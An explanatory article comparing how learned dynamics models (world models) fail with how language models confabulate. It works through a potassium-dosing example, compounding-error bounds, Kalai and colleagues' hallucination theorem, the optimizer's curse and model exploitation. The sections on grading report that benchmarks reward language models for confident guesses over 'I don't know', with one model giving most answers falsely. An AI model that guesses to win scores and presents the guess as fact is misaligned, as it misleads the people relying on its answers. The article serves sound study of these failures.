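# How learned dynamics models fail, compared with language model confabulation

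## The two kinds of model and the claim about trust

A learned dynamics model, or world model, is a computer model trained on data to predict how a situation will change, usually after some action. A language model is trained on text to predict which text comes next. Language models sometimes produce a statement that is fluent, specific and false, which researchers call a confabulation or, more often, a hallucination. Dynamics models sometimes make wrong forecasts. Since late 2025, some researchers and companies have argued that world models are a more trustworthy basis than language models for systems that act in hospitals, factories and robots.

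Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the world-model company World Labs, now describes the term as among "the most overloaded" in AI, according to O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a workable definition in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses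 a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that a world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state.

### A potassium forecast

Suppose a hospital patient has a blood potassium of 3.0 millimoles per litre, below the usual range of roughly 3.5 to 5.0. Too little or too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. A doctor is considering a dose of potassium chloride and wants to know what the level will be in six hours.

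A dynamics model for this task takes two inputs. One is the state, a description of the patient at this moment: the potassium level, kidney function, other drugs, age. The other is the action, here the dose. The output is the predicted next state, with a potassium of, say, 3.4. In symbols,

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state now, aₜ the action, ŝₜ₊₁ the predicted state one step later, and f a function learned from the records of earlier patients. During training, developers adjust f until its predictions lie close to what actually happened next in those records. If the laboratory then measures 3.6 in this patient, the one-step error is 0.2.

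To predict a day ahead in six-hour steps, the model runs four times, and each run after the first takes the previous prediction as its input: ŝₜ₊₂ = f(ŝₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁). This process is called a rollout. The second run starts from 3.4 although the patient is at 3.6, so its prediction can be wrong even if f is accurate for a patient really at 3.4. When such gaps widen from step to step, researchers call this compounding error.

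A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state; a simple example is "give the standard dose whenever potassium is below 3.5." A computer can use a dynamics model to simulate many policies or dosing plans and keep the one with the best forecast. LeCun describes this use in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, with examples ranging from turbojet engines to a sequence of treatments for controlling blood sugar. LeCun says only that with "a good predictive model" of some aspect of the patient's state, one "might" be able to plan this way.

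Information missing from the record limits how good the model can be. The Physical Intelligence Team therefore distinguishes the true state, which is generally hidden, from the partial observation a system receives. For example, most of the body's potassium is inside cells, where a routine blood test does not measure it, so two patients with identical records can respond differently to the same dose.

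Training data also limits the model. States and actions that are rare or absent in the data are out-of-distribution. Healthy kidneys excrete surplus potassium. If the records contain few patients with failing kidneys, the forecast for such a patient is an extrapolation, but the model still outputs an ordinary number with one decimal place. The Physical Intelligence Team warns that the events that matter most, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training dataset.

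### A birthday

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When a user asks for a famous physicist's birthday, the model gives the right date a high probability because the training text contained it many times.

If a user asks for the birthday of a town councillor whose date of birth appeared nowhere in the training text, a date is still a likely continuation, because that text contained many sentences in which a date follows the words "was born on". The probability is spread across the days of the year, and the model picks 14 March. If every day is equally likely, the guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. The sentence reads exactly as it would if the date were known. The model could also have produced "I don't know" if training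 had made that continuation likely enough.

For both the councillor's birthday and the potassium level of the patient with failing kidneys, the data gave the model little or no basis for an answer, but it produced one anyway in the usual format. The birthday is already a fact that someone with access to the right register can look up, but the potassium level six hours from now cannot be checked until a blood test is done at that time.

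### Who claims that world models deserve more trust

The most definite version of the claim is in a press release of 18 December 2025 from Nabla, a company that sells an AI assistant for writing clinical notes. Nabla (2025) announced an exclusive partnership with Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, the company LeCun had just founded. Nabla listed "hallucinations" and "non-deterministic reasoning" among the constraints of language models, and promised that world models would enable "Deterministic, auditable decision-making" and a credible path to regulatory approval for autonomous systems. Alex LeBrun, Nabla's co-founder, spoke of an era in which "reliability, determinism, and simulation matter as much as linguistic intelligence". By March 2026 the promise also included safety, with Groll, Raison and LeBrun (2026) writing of "Safe, deterministic, auditable decision-making" in *AMI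 Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*.

LeCun's argument is broader and starts from action. At Brown in April 2026, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of what they do, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous", as Brown University reported. He told Gamble that predicting consequences is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable" and that language models are completely incapable of it. The argument has merit, since a system that forecasts a potassium of 6.5 before giving a dose can withhold the dose, but it depends on the forecast being right. Whether a language model can forecast consequences can also be tested, by asking one what a dose will do and comparing the answer with the laboratory result.

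Both companies propose using world models alongside language models. LeBrun said in Nabla's release that world models would "complement today's LLMs", and Groll and colleagues wrote of combining the strengths of both and keeping strong human oversight. This matters for the trust claim because a combined system can inherit the errors of both parts. If a language model gets a dose wrong when it turns a conversation into a patient record, the dynamics model starts from a state that includes the wrong dose.

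The people who make the claim stand to gain from it. LeCun is the founder and executive chairman of AMI, and he is also a founding investor in Nabla and its long-time adviser. Nabla announced that LeBrun would become AMI's chief executive while remaining Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist, and Nabla gets first access to AMI's technology. In a Forbes article reposted by MEXC, LeBrun said the chance to apply world models to healthcare was a big reason he took the AMI job. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Two of AMI's investors, Cathay Innovation and HV Capital, had also invested in Nabla. The interview with Gamble introduces AMI as "a Zetta portfolio company", meaning that Zetta is an investor in AMI.

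A commercial interest in a claim is a reason to ask for measurements, though it does not make the claim false. Few measurements are available so far. Nabla's release contains no test of a world model. The clinical research that Groll and colleagues cite is about the existing note-writing assistant, and the benefits they list are less time spent on documentation, lower cognitive load and a better experience for clinicians.

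AMI had no product for outsiders to examine as of September 2026. A timeline by FutureSearch shows how expectations changed. In January LeBrun expected to need "about one year to get the first things we can use in the product". In March LeCun said that the first models would come out "quickly" and go first to partners such as Toyota and Samsung. In April a press report put a saleable product "maybe five years" away, and in July the company indicated that it would spend the rest of the year refining its model. Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president of world models, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) described the same silence across the sector and interpreted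 it as a defence against competitors. AMI Labs' website promises "controllable and safe" systems and lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare as applications, but names no product. Evidence for or against the claim therefore has to come from dynamics models that other people have built and tested.

### Deterministic and correct

A deterministic system returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. This is a property of the function f and doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. Suppose the model predicts a normal potassium of 4.6 for the patient with failing kidneys, but the true level after the dose will be a dangerous 6.2. A doctor who runs the model a thousand times will get 4.6 every time, and may even find the repetition reassuring. A language model that picks its tokens partly at random might give the councillor's birthday as 14 March, then 2 September, then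 30 June, and the inconsistency is at least some indication that something is wrong.

Determinism does not separate the two kinds of model either. A developer can set a language model to take the most probable token at every step. It then gives the same birthday for the councillor on every run, apart from small variations caused by how computers schedule arithmetic, and that birthday is almost certainly wrong. Many dynamics models return a range of outcomes with probabilities attached. The Physical Intelligence Team uses a formal definition in which the transition from one state to the next is a probability distribution, P*(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

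In medicine, it is often better to predict a distribution than a single number. Suppose half of the patients with a certain record have a level of 4.0 after a dose and the other half have 5.8. If developers train a model to return one number and minimize the average squared error, its best output is the mean, 4.9, which none of these patients will have. LeCun makes a similar point about video. He told Gamble that if you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you can predict that it will fall but not in which direction, so a system trained to predict every detail cannot succeed. His remedy is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which turns the input into an abstract representation without the unpredictable details and predicts within that representation. How safe this is depends on which details are left out. The direction in which a pen falls rarely matters, but a sudden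 jump in potassium, which is also hard to predict, matters a great deal.

Determinism is useful because a regulator can repeat a test and get the same result, and a hospital can replay a decision after an accident. For a system to be auditable, an inspector must also be able to see which forecast led to which action. That is easy when the forecast is in millimoles per litre. A forecast in JEPA's representation space is a list of numbers without units, so someone has to build and check another component to translate it. In a related objection to LeCun's approach, the Physical Intelligence Team argues that reconstructing the original input from a compressed representation is a good way to find out what the compression has lost.

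### Where the two kinds overlap

Some world models are closely related to language models. One is Atlas, which World Labs introduced in September 2026 and describes as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" (*Atlas*, 2026). The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and "autoregressive" means the model generates what comes next from what came before. World Labs trained Atlas on text, images, video and 3D data together. In medicine, EHRWorld, which forecasts how hospital patients' conditions will change, also combines the two kinds of model.

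The two kinds of model also overlap because a language model may contain something like a world model. Quanta Magazine reports that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have taken this for granted, but that the evidence up to 2025 pointed to a collection of disconnected rules of thumb. In one experiment, researchers from Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give directions in Manhattan. Its routes were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets. This is an out-of-distribution failure, like the potassium forecast for a patient unlike those in the records. The experiment doesn't establish what much larger models contain, because it tested one model trained for one task.

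Fluent error also occurs outside text. The Physical Intelligence Team notes that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable as a simulator for control if it loses track of hidden state or of cause and effect. A comparison by architecture would therefore not be very useful. The two kinds of model differ in their task, which is to predict a state after an action in one case and to produce text in the other.

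### Five questions

"More trustworthy" is too vague to test as it stands. It contains at least five questions that evidence can answer.

1. How often does the model err? For a language model one can count false answers. A potassium forecast is almost never exactly right, and a miss of 0.1 is harmless where a miss of 1.5 can kill, so a fair comparison has to count the errors that would change a decision.

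2. How do the errors grow? LeCun has long argued that errors in generated text multiply with every token. A rollout also feeds each output back in as the next input, and anyone who uses the argument against language models has to explain why dynamics models escape it.

3. Can anybody notice the error in time? It helps if the model reports its own doubt and the report is calibrated, meaning that forecasts made with 90 per cent confidence come true about 90 per cent of the time. Without that, a doctor has to wait for the next blood test, and by then the patient has had the dose.

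4. What happens when someone optimises against the model? A computer that compares ten thousand dosing plans inside a dynamics model will pick the one with the best forecast. A plan can come out on top because it is good, or because the model happens to be wrong in its favour. If it then does worse in reality, researchers call the result model exploitation. LeCun has said of JEPA-based systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals" which people set for them, in an interview with Newsweek quoted by VentureBeat. What the construction can secure is a plan that reaches the goal according to the model. Whether the patient's potassium gets there as well depends on f. Language models come under a similar pressure when developers train them towards high scores, since on many tests a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

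5. Who comes to harm before somebody finds the error? A wrong birthday in a chat window usually costs a reader some embarrassment. A controller that sets an infusion every hour on the strength of a wrong forecast can act several times before a laboratory result contradicts it. But a language model that drafts prescriptions can hurt the same patient, and a dynamics model whose forecasts a doctor checks before every dose may hurt nobody.

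## What proofs say about how errors arise and grow

The error of a rollout depends on how large an error the model adds at each step and how much it amplifies or shrinks the errors from earlier steps. Given a bound on each, a few lines of algebra give a bound on the error after any number of steps.

### The compounding-error bound

As before, f is the learned model. Let g be the real process and e the largest one-step error. Let L, the model's Lipschitz constant, be the largest factor by which one run of the model can multiply the distance between any two states. For example, if two patients' potassium levels differ by 0.40 and the model predicts levels 0.36 apart after the same dose, the factor for that pair is 0.9.

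L depends a lot on the system being modelled. If two patients with healthy kidneys start at different potassium levels, their levels drift towards the same value, and an accurate model of them has an L below 1. If nothing removes surplus potassium, the difference persists and L is about 1. For a pencil balanced on its tip, L is above 1, because a tiny difference in tilt soon becomes a large one.

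Let d(k) be the distance between the predicted and the true state after k steps. The rollout starts from a true state, so d(0) = 0. At each later step the model receives its own prediction ŝₖ instead of the true state sₖ. The trick is to insert the prediction that the model would have made from the true state (the action is the same throughout, so the formula omits it):

d(k+1) = |f(ŝₖ) − g(sₖ)| ≤ |f(ŝₖ) − f(sₖ)| + |f(sₖ) − g(sₖ)| ≤ L·d(k) + e.

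The old error grows by at most the factor L, and the new step adds at most e. Hence d(1) ≤ e, d(2) ≤ e + Le, d(3) ≤ e + Le + L²e, and after H steps

d(H) ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1 the sum is simply He. With e = 0.01 the limits are:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

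At L = 0.9 the error never exceeds 0.10, however long the rollout. At L = 1.1 the bound on the error reaches 11.6 at 50 steps, which is too large to be useful even for a model with excellent one-step accuracy. In a potassium level, an error of that size would be several times the normal value. Cutting the one-step error e to a tenth also cuts the bound to a tenth, but at L = 1.1 the bound returns to its earlier size after about 24 more steps.

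*SJEPA* (2026) also includes a term for error in the starting state, equal to L^H times that error. Over 50 steps, L^H is about 117 when L = 1.1 and about 0.005 when L = 0.9. The effect of a wrong initial laboratory value therefore fades if the system settles down, but can otherwise make the forecast badly wrong.

### A worst case, in two versions

The formula gives an upper bound, and the actual error can be far lower. The derivation covers the worst case, in which every step adds the maximum error in the most harmful direction and stretches the existing error as much as possible. If L is 1 and errors of 0.01 point up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical error after 50 steps is about 0.07 instead of 0.50.

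*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a general form of the bound that also covers random outcomes. It also shows that the bound is tight for deterministic linear systems, so no smaller bound can hold for all systems. Suppose a quantity grows by 10 per cent per step, and a model predicts the same growth plus an extra 0.01 each step. The model's prediction is off by 0.01 after one step and by 11.6 after fifty, which is the most the bound allows.

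The middle of the derivation can also go another way. Instead of the model's prediction from the true state, one can insert what reality would do from the predicted state:

d(k+1) ≤ |f(ŝₖ) − g(ŝₖ)| + |g(ŝₖ) − g(sₖ)|.

The final formula looks the same, but L now belongs to the real process, and e is the model's error at the states the rollout visits. Asadi and colleagues derived both versions and took the smaller limit. They assumed that e holds for every state and action, so their two versions differ only in L. Two recent papers assume less about e. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning and not the World Labs model of the same name, uses the learned model's L and needs e to hold only along real trajectories. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the real system's L and needs e to hold at the states the rollouts visit.

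A developer can estimate e along true trajectories, because ordinary test data consist of true states and what followed them. The error is harder to estimate at states that exist only in a faulty forecast, since no hospital record contains the outcome for a combination of blood values that never occurred. An engineer can set a simulator to such a state and observe what follows, but a doctor can't do this with a patient. Even along true trajectories the estimate is incomplete, because a test set gives the average error or the largest error in a sample, while the theorem requires the largest error across all trajectories of interest, including those under doses that doctors rarely chose.

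The version with the estimable e needs the learned model's L. L is a property of f, so finding it requires no patient, but finding the largest stretch over all pairs of states is hard. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured a substitute. They ran small models for 20 steps from 240 random pairs of internal states and recorded the stretch that 95 per cent of pairs stayed below. It was 2.5 for a simulated pendulum and about 3 for a pole balanced on a cart, or roughly 1.05 per step. Adding a training penalty for multi-step disagreement lowered the pendulum's figure to 1.7, still above 1, and lowered the figure for a video of drifting digits from 5.0 to 1.0. Bhand and Joshi warn that this measurement does not guarantee an upper limit, since one sampled pair in twenty stretches more and unsampled pairs may too.

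Developers can also design the model so that the powers of L do not appear. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses layer normalisation, a rescaling inside the network that caps how far the average forecast can move in one step. After H steps, the average forecast is at most H times that cap from its starting point, so this distance cannot grow exponentially, but the forecast can still be wrong within that limit.

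In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) replace the rollout with a model that predicts the final state in one run, without feedback, from the starting state and the whole list of actions. They concede that this "relocates" the difficulty, because the jump from a start to a distant end is harder to learn than a single step. They also write that an L above 1 is "the norm rather than the exception" in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects.

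### From writing a text to judging it

The compounding-error bound takes the one-step error as given. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposed an explanation of how the original error arises in language models. A revised version appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The proof concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and it holds even if every sentence in that text is true.

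The proof links writing to an easier task, which is to sort valid texts from invalid ones. Half the texts to be sorted are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as invalid otherwise.

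A wrong quiz answer of either kind has a counterpart in what the model writes:

- If an error has a probability above the threshold, the model will write that error with at least that probability.
- If many valid statements fall below the threshold, a calibrated model puts as much total probability on low-probability texts as the training distribution does. The valid texts among them are too few to absorb it, so most of it goes to errors.

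Adding up both cases gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz failure rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's training score.

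In the town councillor example, the date of birth appears nowhere in the training text. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5 per cent. Nothing in the data favours one date over another, so any attempt to sort true dates from false ones fails about half the time. The formula then gives an error rate near 100 per cent for a calibrated model that answers such questions with a date.

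### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such questions are using a method due to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once, the estimated chance that the next birthday statement is about someone new is also a fifth. A model can memorize the birthdays in its training set, but it has only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a new person's birthday correctly. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

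The exact theorem has corrections. With s for the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact, and N for the number of training examples, it states that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If s is 20 per cent, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18 per cent. With a million examples, the minimum is just under 8 per cent. With ten thousand, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guaranteed minimum. For large N the bound is close to the best possible, because the paper also proves that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about s.

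The theorem fits the observation that language models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. But they have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references to a second cause: the model represents the material badly. Another example of this cause is that the language model DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not in letters. According to Kalai and colleagues, follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between facts seen once, calibration and false answers.

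### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Developers train a language model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Suppose a test asks for someone's birthday and gives one point for the right answer and nothing for any other response. A random date has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better choice however small the chance of being right. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave only partial credit.

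They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many false answers. If scoring deducted a point for each false answer, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

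Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the question. If a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 75 per cent, a mistake loses three points. In February 2026 they tried this on four models, together with a simple safeguard that generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy; Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71 to 61 per cent. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the safeguard raised every model's score. At stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

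### Assumptions and objections

The lower bound applies to calibrated models that have only gone through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes anything up. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it does not imitate the distribution of human text. The theorem therefore does not support headlines that mathematics has proved chatbots will always hallucinate.

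The bound on facts seen once also assumes that each answer is random and independent of all others, and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Real facts are often connected. For example, a report of a councillor's birthday party in spring rules out most dates for the birthday, and a model that uses such clues can make fewer errors than the bound predicts.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined the 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala that this bound builds on. They point out that the theorem has no notion of truth apart from the training source and assumes all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Within the same framework, they proved that any tendency to produce statements absent from the training data, which they call innovation, leads to false statements with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Giving up calibration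 therefore doesn't help unless the model also stops producing unseen statements. This makes the problem harder than it appears from the original theorem, since a model that only repeats its training text is of little use.

The argument about grading has a different weakness. Its mathematics is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on the claim that developers optimise for leaderboard scores. The paper cites the scoring rules and the four-model trial as evidence, but does not compare models trained under different rules. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objected that the idea "isn't new", and the paper traces penalties for wrong answers back to 1970. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be.

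### LeCun's argument about long texts

LeCun argues that language models accumulate errors because each token they generate is fed back as input. The Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduce the posts in which he made this argument. Let e be the probability that a token leaves the set of correct answers, not a distance as in the compounding-error bound. The chance that a text of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun thinks that training can reduce e but cannot remove the problem, and that the solution is a model that does not generate text token by token.

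Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that if e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1 per cent, the chance of a correct text halves about every 70 tokens. A 500-token text would then be correct 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent if e were 0.1 per cent. Miranda accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired.

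The share of answers that contain an error depends heavily on whether token errors are independent. Suppose answers are 500 tokens long and 1 per cent of tokens are wrong, an average of five per answer. If the errors are independent, almost no answer is free of them. If they are instead concentrated in one answer out of ten, with fifty errors each, the average is the same but nine answers out of ten have no errors. There is good reason to expect errors in text to cluster, since a model that gets the councillor's birthday wrong will probably also get the age and star sign wrong, while its answer about Einstein may contain no errors. The risk is also uneven within a sentence, since most of it lies in the two or three tokens that give the date and the surrounding words add very little.

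*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself, which Sawtell-Rickson considers a reasonable rebuttal. Miranda suggests a model in which a text is either on track or off track, with some chance of returning. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the track and a 10 per cent chance of getting back, the share of texts on track levels off at about 91 per cent as the texts get longer. An external checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, makes returning more likely because the system can discard a bad step and try again. Miranda proposes testing which curve fits real systems.

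A commenter in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made the related objection that if writing out intermediate steps raises the chance of a correct final answer, errors cannot simply pile up with length. The letter-counting example supports this. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, counted the letters reliably with a chain of several hundred tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 failed when it answered with a single digit. The two models differ, so length may not be the only cause, but under (1 − e)^n the longer answer should have been less reliable.

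The replies refute the formula as a general law of language models, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that a system that never checks its own output can drift off course in a long text.

### Whether the argument counts against rollouts

That weaker claim also applies to rollouts. LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n, does not apply directly, because a predicted potassium level is almost never exactly right even after one step. The outcome depends on whether early errors fade or grow, and L limits how much they can grow. If L is below 1, early errors fade, a form of recovery that the formula rules out. If L is above 1, a small error can grow exponentially, and the rollout contains no new measurement that could correct it.

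*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, describes a dynamics model for small drones that has the same structure. The paper calls compounding error "intrinsic to predictive modeling" when a model feeds predicted states back into itself, and offers JEPA as the alternative. But its own predictor also runs on its previous output, step after step, in the abstract representation space.

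A better representation may reduce e or L, and Rao and colleagues train over the whole rollout so that late errors count, but the bound still applies. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves it for this kind of abstract state, and *SJEPA* adds that a compact model does not guarantee an L below 1.

A fair comparison must give both kinds of model the same access to outside correction. A controller that receives blood test results every six hours restarts each forecast from a measured state, and a proof checker provides a similar correction for a language model. Comparing a dynamics model that receives new measurements with a language model that writes a thousand tokens unchecked would mostly test the effect of the measurements.

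### Feedback and missing facts

The compounding-error formula gives an upper bound on a dynamics model's error, and the actual error may be far smaller. For a calibrated language model that meets the theorem's assumptions, the share of facts seen only once in training sets a lower bound on error. An upper bound for one kind of model and a lower bound for the other don't prove that either kind is more accurate.

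The proofs also describe different causes. Errors compound through feedback, because the model takes its own small mistake as input and may return a larger one. If it gets a new measurement at every step, the error is at most e. The false birthday is wrong at the first attempt, without any feedback, and Kalai and colleagues stress that their analysis doesn't depend on word-by-word generation. A shorter answer would not help, but an entry in the register or an answer of "I don't know" would.

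A dynamics model can also lack information, as with the patient whose kidneys are failing. In that case, the error e is already large at the first step, and the rollout carries it forward. Records from a thousand more patients with failing kidneys would improve the forecast for the next one, because the response to potassium follows physiology. But learning a thousand other councillors' birthdays would not help a language model predict this councillor's.

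## What proofs say about planning inside an imperfect model

If a doctor has already chosen a dose and then checks the model's forecast for it, the forecast will be too high for some patients and too low for others. The error is more often too optimistic when a program compares many doses and keeps the one with the best forecast, because this search favours doses whose effect the model overestimates.

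### Ten equally good plans

Suppose each of ten dosing plans would keep a patient's potassium in the normal range for 12 of the next 24 hours. The model's forecast for each plan is unbiased, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 hours. The highest of the ten forecasts will still average about 15.1 hours. If the program picks the plan with that forecast, the patient will on average spend about three fewer hours in the normal range than the model predicted.

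The calculation follows an example by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. With three equally good options, the best-looking estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. This average error rises to 1.54 with ten options. With ten thousand plans it is about 3.85, and the best-looking forecast in the potassium example would be close to 20 hours.

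Smith and Winkler proved that this "optimizer's curse" affects any set of options with unbiased estimates. The chosen plan's forecast is at least as high as the truly best plan's forecast, but its true value is no higher than the best plan's true value. The chosen plan's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best plan's forecast error, which averages zero.

The overestimate shrinks if the plans share their errors. A model that misjudges the patient's kidneys may shift all ten forecasts by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. The overestimate also shrinks when the plans differ more in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their original simulation.

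*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, points out that an inflated forecast does not necessarily lead to a bad choice. The program cannot choose wrongly among ten equally good plans, but it can when the model forecasts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose the standard plan gives 12 hours and the model forecasts it exactly, while ten unusual plans give only 10 hours and their forecasts have a standard deviation of 3. Each unusual plan has about a one in four chance of looking better than the standard one, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 95 per cent. The program therefore nearly always picks one of the unusual plans, which are worse and have the least data behind them.

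Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each forecast as a noisy measurement and pull it towards a prior expectation, with noisier forecasts pulled further. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and nobody has a good answer for a dose that doctors have rarely given.

### The simulation lemma

The ten-plan example takes the error in each forecast as given. The simulation lemma bounds that error in terms of the model's one-step errors. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

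Suppose each six-hour step in the normal range earns a reward of 1 and any other step earns 0. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, so later rewards count for less. These weights add up to h = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, h is 10 steps and no policy can have a value above 10.

Let p be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, over all states and actions. For example, if a dose leads to a normal level 90 per cent of the time and the model's figure is 89 per cent, the share is 0.01. Let r be the largest error in the predicted reward, V the real value of a policy and V̂ its value in the model. Then

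|V − V̂| ≤ r·h + p·h(h − 1).

Errors in predicted rewards add up in proportion to the horizon, while errors in the predicted next state add up roughly with its square, because a wrong state can make every later step wrong too.

Lobel and Parr (2024) improved the formula in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The older proof lets the model misplace a share p of the probability at every step without end, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the forecast and reality still have in common. After t steps this overlap is at least (1 − p)^t. Only the rest can earn a different reward, and the difference is at most 1 per step. Adding up the weighted differences, with correct rewards, gives

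|V − V̂| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)p).

For p = 0.01 and h = 11, the old limit is 1.1 and the new one is 1. At h = 101, the new limit is 50.5, while the old limit is 101, which is useless because no value can exceed 101.

The lemma does not include the stretch factor L from the compounding-error bound. It treats any forecast that has left the true path as a complete loss, however close it still is, so further stretching cannot increase the loss.

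Both formulas compare a single policy's value in the model with its value in reality. Lobel and Parr show that a program choosing the policy with the highest V̂ can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the limit, because V̂ may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by the full limit.

### Reversed rankings

A planner only needs the model to put policies in the right order. If the model overrates every policy by the same amount, the planner still finds the best one. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), at Edinburgh and Stanford, therefore define exploitation by order in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π has the higher value in reality and π′ has the higher value in the model:

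V(π) > V(π′) and V̂(π′) > V̂(π).

The main theorem covers rich sets of policies. A policy may choose at random, for instance by giving the standard dose with 30 per cent probability at a certain potassium level. A set is rich if it contains a policy that stays in the set after any small enough change to its probabilities. On such a set, the model's ranking of policies either matches the real ranking exactly or reverses at least one pair. The only exception is when every policy has the same value in the model or in reality.

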